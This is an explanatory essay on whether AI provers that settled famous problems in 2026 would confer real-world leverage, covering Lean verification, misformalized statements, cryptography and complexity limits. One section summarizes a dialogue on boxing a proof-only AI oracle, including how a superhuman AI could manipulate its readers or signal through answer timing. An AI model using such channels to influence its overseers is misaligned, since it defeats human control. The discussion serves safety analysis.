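# Whether superhuman formal mathematics would confer real-world leverage

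## Formal proof, machine provers and what counts as leverage

Formal mathematics is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. A machine prover is an AI system that finds proofs, either in such a language or in ordinary prose. In 2026 machine provers began to settle problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers. The value of this ability outside mathematics is much less clear. Some theorems would let whoever has them read other people's messages, but most would have no effect outside the field.

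### Formal proof and Lean

A formal proof spells out every step, whereas a proof in a journal leaves most of them for the reader to fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that a program called a proof assistant does the checking. Writing such proofs used to take people a long time, about 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines.

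Most machine provers use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof may cite. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how a Lean proof is built. The finished proof is a data structure called a proof term, which encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. Users, human or machine, rarely write this term directly. They issue short commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of things still to prove. For instance, if the goal is to show that a formula holds for every whole number, the induction tactic replaces that goal with two smaller ones, showing that the formula holds for 0 and showing that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. When no goals remain, Lean passes the proof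 term to its kernel, a small program that checks whether the term proves the statement.

According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms. A faulty tactic may produce a bad proof term, but the kernel will reject it. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own checkers, concludes that anyone who trusts the checker can ignore how the proof was found. An accepted proof therefore has the same standing whether it comes from an AI system that nobody understands or from a careful professor.

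The kernel is still software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in the kernel. An out-of-date version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after the bug report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lawrence Paulson, a veteran of the rival assistant Isabelle, was unimpressed by independent checkers as a safeguard. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed.

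That is a fair complaint about just adding more checkers. Since October, Lean has shipped with a better one, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof of its own soundness, assuming set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) concedes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a compiler bug could still undermine it, and a second version written in another programming language guards against that.

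A subtler failure is a formal statement that does not match the intended theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard proposes four questions, which Torres (2026) condenses in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: whether the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof depends on exploiting a bug in the kernel. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI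 never claimed that it did). The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four tests within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), long before anyone could have read it.

Some philosophers refuse to call such a thing a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. This is a persuasive account of what mathematicians want, but it matters less for real-world leverage, since a code-breaking procedure works whether or not its owner understands why.

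### Training on the verdict

Machine provers also learn from the automatic verdict. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) the whole reward fits in one line:

R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise,

where x is the statement of a theorem and y an attempted proof. The model generates many attempts, and the training procedure adjusts it so that attempts like the successful ones become more probable. This is reinforcement learning, and here it needs no human grader.

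AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, used the method on a large scale. A language model first turned about one million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or refute them, Lean checked the attempts, and the network trained on the ones that succeeded. Hubert and colleagues point out that even a mistranslated problem was useful, because the system could still try to prove or refute it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also uses Lean's response to every tactic in training, which can show, for example, that a five-step proof went wrong at step three.

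A business plan allows nothing of the kind. Somebody has to judge it, or wait years to see how it turns out.

### Four kinds of output

What a machine prover delivers may be a fact, an algorithm, an impossibility result or a statement about a model.

A fact changes what people can do mainly when it surprises them. The Riemann hypothesis is a fact, but Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true and had written hundreds of papers on what would follow. Anyone who wanted to act on it could have done so already.

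An algorithm is a procedure that someone can run. The proof guarantees that its answer will be right and often bounds the number of steps it will take. A proof that a fast algorithm exists usually contains the algorithm, though some proofs show that one exists without producing it.

An impossibility result proves that something can't be done. For example, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is the most famous impossibility result and the most misread. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that it concerns what follows from one particular set of axioms, not truths that nobody can ever prove. A statement that can't be proved from one set is trivially provable from another that includes it as an axiom. Impossibility results give no new ability, but they can prevent wasted effort. They can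 also offer protection. For example, a proof that no feasible method breaks a certain cipher would be very valuable to the people who use it.

The last kind concerns a mathematical description of some real system. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of moving fluids, can break down under a suitable outside force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* took this to mean that the equations are fundamentally flawed. Real water consists of molecules, and the equations stop describing it before anything becomes infinite, so the proof doesn't show that water can behave this way. How much such a theorem reveals about the world depends on model fidelity, meaning how closely the description matches the real system.

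### Running time

Computer scientists measure an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Suppose that one algorithm needs n³ steps and another 2ⁿ. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

| Input size n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125,000 | about 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
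| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Growth like n³ is polynomial and growth like 2ⁿ is exponential, and a faster computer does little to close the gap. The usual notation, O(n³), drops constant factors because they stop mattering once n is large enough, but this can mislead for smaller n. An algorithm that takes 10²⁰ × n² steps counts as O(n²), yet at n = 50 it needs about 200 million times as many steps as one that takes 2ⁿ steps. Asymptotic running time, the growth for very large inputs, is therefore only a first indication of speed.

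### Public-key encryption

Much of modern secrecy relies on some computations being easy and others hard. Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a password. Each user publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps private the key that unlocks it. In RSA, a scheme from 1977, the user starts from two secret primes, for example 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, someone computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The private exponent is calculated from the secret primes. It is 7 because multiplying it by the public exponent gives 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11, but real keys use products of more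 than 600 digits, and the scheme is safe only as long as factoring those takes impractically long. No theorem guarantees that it must, so a purely mathematical discovery could let someone read other people's messages.

### Leverage and the provability oracle

Leverage is the ability to gain money, information, control or military strength that others cannot soon match or block. That last condition excludes most mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis might win a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, but once it was public, everyone could use the theorem equally. A secret method for factoring large numbers would give its holder leverage until the targets changed their encryption.

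According to an older argument, a pure prover would have nothing decisive to offer. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for the online encyclopedia Arbital, a character named Alice proposes a safe AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that a machine much cleverer than people could manipulate whoever reads the answers, or send signals through their timing. Alice keeps narrowing the channel until the machine may only submit proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, written in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms of mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it.

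Bob agrees that this might be safe, but complains that it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Most of the work in his own field, the mathematical theory of safe AI, is thinking up theorems, so such a machine would have put the field ahead by a week or perhaps a month. Letting the machine suggest theorems would make it more useful, but would also give it back a rich channel for influencing its makers.

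Bob requires the machine to protect the world from other AI systems, but leverage requires much less. The complaint also fits some fields better than others. A code-breaker knows exactly what to ask for: a 10,000-bit program that factors any 600-digit product of two primes in a feasible number of steps. A single answer of 1 would show only that such a program exists, but further questions could extract its code, by asking whether there is one that begins with 0, then 00, and so on. This takes at most two questions per bit, so 20,000 questions are enough to recover the whole program, provided that the machine can find the proofs.

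An oracle that always answered correctly whether a statement is provable could solve problems that no computer can. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* gives the argument. One could ask the oracle whether the axioms of arithmetic prove that a certain program stops. If the program does stop, a proof exists, because one can write out every step. An answer of "no" therefore means that the program runs forever, and Turing showed that no computer can decide in general whether a program stops. Real machine provers only search for proofs. Finding one settles the matter, but if a prover finds none, the statement may be false, true but unprovable from the axioms, or just too hard for that machine.

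### The warning-sign dispute

The machine provers of 2026 can interact with people and produce more than a yes-or-no answer. Claude, a general-purpose model, proved the Riemann hypothesis in collaboration with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and the proof reopened the argument about what such ability implies. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that might get there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the reasoning behind the comparison, which is that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

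The Riemann hypothesis had long been a symbol. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, possibly due to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. But the danger in that scenario comes from the machine's goal and its control over matter, and almost any hard problem would have served. The scenario therefore doesn't support Yudkowsky's case, which depends on the claim about testing.

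Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models that solve the hardest problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, adds that the proof took months of expert human guidance. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that similar leaps in AI research will follow soon, but considers it lucky that superhuman research arrived before broad real-world autonomy.

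A lot depends on how much time and money a test takes and how reliable it is. According to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), nanoda checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. Programmers have something close to this, because they can run their code. AI researchers can measure whether a new training method helps, although each experiment takes money and computing time. Planning a wedding is harder to test, because each wedding happens once and the guests disagree about how it went. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for mathematics, software and some parts of AI research, and gives little reason to expect the same skill in diplomacy.

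### Questions for an assessor

Someone who hears that a machine has proved something important can ask these questions in order, since a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. What exactly did the machine prove, and does the formal statement match the announcement?
2. Is the result a fact, an algorithm, an impossibility result or a statement about a model?
3. Was missing mathematics the real obstacle? Some problems are hard for every method, and some systems stay unpredictable whatever anyone proves about them.
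4. Does the improvement appear at the input sizes that occur in practice, on machines that exist?
5. If the result relies on a model, how well does the model match the real system, and does the holder have the data to use it?
6. What would the holder gain, and how soon could others match or block it?
7. How long would it take to get from the theorem to a working use?

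## Establishing what machine provers can do

An assessor needs to know whether a machine really proved a theorem, and how much people helped, before asking what the theorem is worth. Company announcements are often vague on both points. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, is the best place to start because DeepMind tested it on a public exam set by outsiders and later described the method in *Nature*.

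### AlphaProof

People had written too few proofs in Lean to train a strong prover, so Google DeepMind began AlphaProof's training by translating practice problems into Lean. It used an adapted version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate them, according to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

The next step is search. The first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, shows what this involves. It asks for every real number α such that

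⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. A prover has to guess the answer before it can prove anything. Suppose it guesses "every whole number". For α = 1 and n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which isn't a multiple of 2, so the guess is wrong and Lean will accept a short refutation. "Every even whole number" does better. For α = 2 the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. The hard part is to prove that nothing except the even numbers works.

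For each guess, AlphaProof builds a tree of possible proofs, starting from the Lean statement. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how promising each resulting position is, and the search concentrates on the most promising ones. If a tactic splits a goal in two, the search has to prove both resulting goals. DeepMind took the approach from AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go. The network trains on each proof that Lean accepts, so it can move on to harder statements.

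For hard problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations on the problem, proved the ones it could and learned from those proofs until it found a full solution. An easier variation on the problem above might allow only whole numbers for α, or only numbers between 0 and 1. This training takes a lot of computation because AlphaProof has to repeat it for every hard problem.

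At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. These included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two prominent mathematicians marked the answers and gave the combined system 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Students get two sessions of 4.5 hours, but the systems needed up to three days for some problems, and people had translated all six into Lean by hand. The running time is the more serious reservation, because the translation is mostly routine for a Lean expert and doesn't contain the idea of the proof. According to Nature Asia, the AlphaProof paper also reports limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

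### Gold-level results and later Lean provers

A year later, in July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini called Deep Think reached a gold-level score at the olympiad, and an OpenAI system did about as well, according to *AlphaProof at the IMO*. Each solved five of the six problems, this time within the students' time limit. Both systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate anything into Lean, but people had to grade the proofs because Lean couldn't check them.

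Lean provers improved as well. Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, also proved five of the 2025 problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which anyone can download, uses the common technique of breaking a theorem into smaller claims and proving them one at a time.

By 2026 machines were formalizing some of the longest proofs in mathematics. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed a list of 100 formalization challenges that people had worked on for 20 years, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The startup Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. Both projects translated existing proofs into formal language and filled in gaps. Anthropic's system followed a 1995 account of the human proof, so its success is weak evidence that a machine can discover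 a proof of its own.

The evidence for discovery comes from open problems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) conclude that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". This is strong testimony because they wrote the piece partly to warn against rushing to formalize everything.

### Open problems solved in 2026

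In May AI produced a result on the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which algebraic geometers had failed to settle in 87 years. The conjecture is that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. A counterexample is relatively easy to check, because one only has to calculate that the map is of the right kind and sends two different points to the same place.

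Solving the Navier–Stokes problem was a bigger goal. On 3 September the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the problem was still open but that a mainly AI-generated solution was "increasingly realistic" (Tao 2026). OpenAI announced one on 8 September (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). TechSpot reported that the computing cost millions of dollars. OpenAI's theorem is about a fluid acted on by an outside force, which the official wording of the million-dollar prize problem permits.

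Lean accepted a formal version of the proof, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found, in a paper that Torres summarizes, that this version does not correspond to OpenAI's written proof. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean may repair it or find a different proof, so the theorem can be right even if the published explanation is wrong. Anyone who wants to reuse the method, rather than just rely on the theorem, should start from the Lean code.

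Human mathematicians working with AI were close behind. Also on 8 September, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down under a smooth outside force. They had formalized the proof in Lean. Tao (2026) explains that it extends a method by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which adds small, rapid ripples to a flow. The slower motion amplifies the ripples until they dominate, and then the method adds still finer ones.

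On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster strengthened the Navier–Stokes result by showing that the flow can break down without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao 2026) outlines the Navier–Stokes proof. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Experts had already thought this approach might work. AI helped carry it out, which is valuable but different from finding an approach nobody had thought of.

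OpenAI's mass release on 6 October contained about 375 results in about 720 papers, since OpenAI often split one result over several files. Buzzard counts 722 papers. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 results in 719 files, and Quanta Magazine reports 377 results. The gap between 722 and 719 may come from three papers that OpenAI retracted because of a sign error. Alpöge's timeline lists an OpenAI announcement on 6 October, and on 16 October Avigad and colleagues referred to "last week's" release.

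None of the retracted papers came with Lean code. About 45% of all the papers did, according to Xena, covering 290 theorems. If each of these is a separate result, about 250 of the 375, or two-thirds, have code that at least states the main theorem. Three retractions among 722 papers is a low error rate, but it counts only the mistakes found so far. Many of the Lean files had also not been systematically checked by mid-November.

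Mathematicians who publish a theorem usually say which steps needed new ideas and which were well known. Huiberts complains that OpenAI's papers do not attribute ideas properly, which makes it harder to judge how much of the mathematics the machine invented.

The Riemann hypothesis came next, on 20 November. OpenAI's October release had included work on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same numbers. Tao called that work the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years". Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October and ends 41 days later with a complete proof on 16 November. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim from one function to a family of related functions. Alpöge released it only as Lean code, in 175,187 files.

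### Checking the statement and the assumptions

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The people who made the proof therefore had no say in what it had to prove. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

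Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib lacks, and a mistake in a definition can change what the theorem says. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The statement that Axiom proved about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is formalized correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for a theorem already known to be true, since a garbled version would probably be false. A proof is much weaker evidence when the theorem is new, because nobody knows in advance what should be provable.

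The code may also prove less than the paper. One paper in OpenAI's release proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but Xena points out that the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw the paper alongside a successful Lean check could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole paper.

Lean also lets anyone declare a new axiom, so a prover that got stuck could add the missing step as an assumption, and the code would still compile. To catch this, a reviewer can have Lean list every axiom behind the final theorem. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein did this for the Riemann proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the independent checker nanoda then went through all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems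 without finding an error. Such a check needs powerful hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes.

### How much a human steered

Lean can't show who had the ideas, but Alpöge gives a fairly specific account in a letter that Mowshowitz quotes at length. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he mentions tens of steps that astonished him. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so his praise for its product should be treated with some caution. But he was in a position to know, and his account plays down his own role.

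OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt each, according to Quanta's count, which Torres cites. That makes the October release better evidence of what a machine can do alone, even though the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous. The difference matters for leverage because the owner of a machine that needs only one prompt per problem can try thousands of problems at once, without having to employ one of the few first-rate number theorists to guide it for months.

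### Which problems the machine failed to solve

A list of successes is weak evidence of reliability unless the number of attempts is known. OpenAI's 375 results would mean a success rate of 75% if the company had tried 500 problems, but less than 1% if it had tried 50,000. A prover with the lower rate could still be useful to someone who wants any new theorem, but it would be unlikely to help someone with one particular problem, such as breaking a certain cipher.

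The olympiad avoids this difficulty because the organizers choose the problems, so the record includes the two combinatorics problems that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry failed to solve in 2024. Research mathematics has no such set of problems, but a famous problem can serve a similar purpose if people name it as a test beforehand. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that earlier in the year one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance.

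This only partly answers the charge of cherry-picking, because people had also named P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), and it was still open in late November. The Riemann result shows that machines can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics with expert help, but not how likely they are to solve the next one.

### Whether anyone can read the proof

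Tao ranks the three results of 20 November by how well people have understood them. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes paper has a clear strategy but still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean. When Alpöge had an AI system write it out in ordinary language, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty". Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models within two days of the release, but it assumed thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

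The Lean code shrank quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. A day later Rubinstein reported that it proved the same five theorems and passed all six checkers he ran. Most of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, and the length of a machine's first proof is a poor measure of the theorem's depth.

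Reading a proof shows whether its ideas will work elsewhere. An assessor can't learn from Lean's check, for example, whether the Riemann methods could also speed up factoring. But a readable proof can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it that they had found with the help of AI models.

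### Forecasts made shortly before

Few people expected these results. The Lemmata blog post *alphaproof and the imo*, written before the 2025 olympiad, said that anything humans would consider creative "remains out of reach", but allowed that AlphaProof might surprise everyone that summer. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus projected a Riemann proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it projected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't update their numbers, so their real expectation was probably a little earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

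After the October release, Tao said he thought mathematicians working with AI could have a full proof by 2050, and one arrived 24 years before that date. Claude did worse when asked for the chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later recognized that its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question itself as a hint that somebody might already have done it.

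The forecasts were all too late, but making every predicted date earlier is a crude correction. After the Riemann proof, the price on a prediction market implied a better than even chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low but the jump was an overreaction. The Riemann proof is good evidence that machine provers are stronger than forecasters had thought, but it provides no information about how hard P versus NP is.

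## Separating missing insight from hardness and chaos

A machine prover may fail to solve a problem because the problem needs an idea nobody has had yet, or because no idea could solve it. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI behind OpenAI's October release solved under 10% of the problems it received, which suggests that OpenAI tried more than 3,700 problems to get its roughly 370 results. Better provers will probably solve some of the others, but that is no reason to expect them to solve them all.

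For decades number theorists failed to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that in October an OpenAI model ruled them out in eight pages, and that the Oxford mathematician Ben Green then cut the proof to five. The problem turned out to need only an idea, since there was a short proof that people had missed.

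Some other obstacles can never be overcome by a new idea. The strongest evidence of such an obstacle is a theorem that rules out a solution, but these theorems have conditions that real problems often don't meet.

### Proved limits

Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. A short proof starts by supposing that a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite: if H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. In the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, so no tool can reliably detect, for example, every program that leaks a password.

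The halting theorem rules out a method that decides for every program whether it stops, but allows one that does so for most programs people write and returns no answer for the rest. In the 2000s, Microsoft researchers built Terminator, a tool that could prove that many routines in Windows device drivers stop. A better prover could help such a tool leave fewer cases unanswered.

Other problems are solvable, but only slowly. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that a computer can solve some problems in n³ steps that it can't solve in n², and some in exponential time that it can't solve in polynomial time. The proof resembles Turing's. A program with the larger time limit can simulate each program with the smaller one on some input and output the opposite answer, so it solves a problem that none of them can.

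The problems in that proof are artificial, but some games are just as hard. In the early 1980s researchers proved that deciding who wins from a given position takes exponential time in chess, checkers and Go (under Japanese rules), if the board can be any size. These theorems don't apply to the ordinary chessboard, which has only 64 squares. They also concern perfect play, and chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, because winning only requires playing better than the opponent.

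Codebreaking also has a proved limit. A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the sender combines with the message letter by letter. If an eavesdropper intercepts XKQ, one key turns it into YES, another into NOW, and every other three-letter message also has exactly one key that produces it. All the keys are equally likely, so the intercepted letters reveal nothing except the length of the message. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and even a superintelligence could learn nothing more from the letters. But the proof requires that the key be random, secret and never used twice. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads during the Second World War, which let American codebreakers read some of the messages.

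Quantum computers face limits as well. Finding one marked item in an unsorted list of a trillion takes an ordinary computer 500 billion lookups on average. A quantum computer needs about 800,000, because the number grows with the square root of the list's length. A theorem from the 1990s shows that no quantum method can improve on that rate, assuming the list has no structure to exploit. Factoring has such structure, so a large quantum computer could break RSA.

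AI systems are now proving new limits too. In November 2026, one proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns yes-or-no questions about huge numbers of random bits. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the result rules out a class of very large quantum speedups that most experts didn't expect to exist. It therefore doesn't set back anyone's plans for quantum computers.

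### Conjectured limits

Many limits that matter in practice are unproven. The most famous is P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes only 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one, and there are far too many to try. This problem is NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of others, which means that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP.

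A stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost all outputs. Multiplying two large primes, as RSA does, may be one. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. The converse doesn't follow, because an NP problem could be hard in some cases and still be easy in typical ones. Most encryption needs typical cases to be hard.

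Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, drafted a post on why people believed several such conjectures. For each, one reason he gave was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one. In October 2026, two years after he wrote the draft, AI refuted three of these conjectures: the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one about finding three numbers that add up to zero, and one about finding the shortest routes in a network. Gasarch published the draft in the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) and was glad that AI had at least proved a fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, which made him "1-for-4". In an earlier post, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had acknowledged that nobody could be sure of such assumptions, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon.

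Years of failed human attempts are therefore weak evidence that a problem is truly hard. P ≠ NP has somewhat better support. In his draft, Gasarch found the failures less convincing than the fact that a fast algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all of NP. He wished he had a similar argument for the other conjectures, but they had only 15 to 20 equivalent problems each, or none that he mentioned. He stressed that this argument is not a proof.

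### P versus NP and VP versus VNP in December 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, as Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*.

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which settles an algebraic relative of the problem. OpenAI released another proof later that day, and both came with Lean code. The theorem concerns two formulas that turn a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With 20 rows and columns, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs let many terms of the determinant cancel, so a computer can find it in a few thousand steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

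The new theorem says that none exists, provided that the method only adds and multiplies. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that an n × n permanent needs at least

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant c. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound for a table with 1,000 rows would be about 3 million operations, fewer than the billion in n³. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ. The theorem therefore rules out a polynomial formula for all n, but it would permit a very fast one at sizes that people use.

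The theorem doesn't settle P versus NP either. Besides adding and multiplying, an ordinary program can look at individual bits and branch on them, so it might compute the permanent quickly in a way the theorem doesn't cover. Fortnow concludes that the proof supplies no technique for handling the full power of computation.

Researchers have also proved that some techniques can't settle P versus NP. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mentions a barrier that involves oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer some kind of question in one step. P equals NP if every computer is given a certain oracle, but not if every computer is given a certain other one. An argument that works whatever oracle the computers have therefore can't settle the real question. Such a barrier rules out a method, so a proof will need a new kind of idea, but it doesn't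 show that no proof exists.

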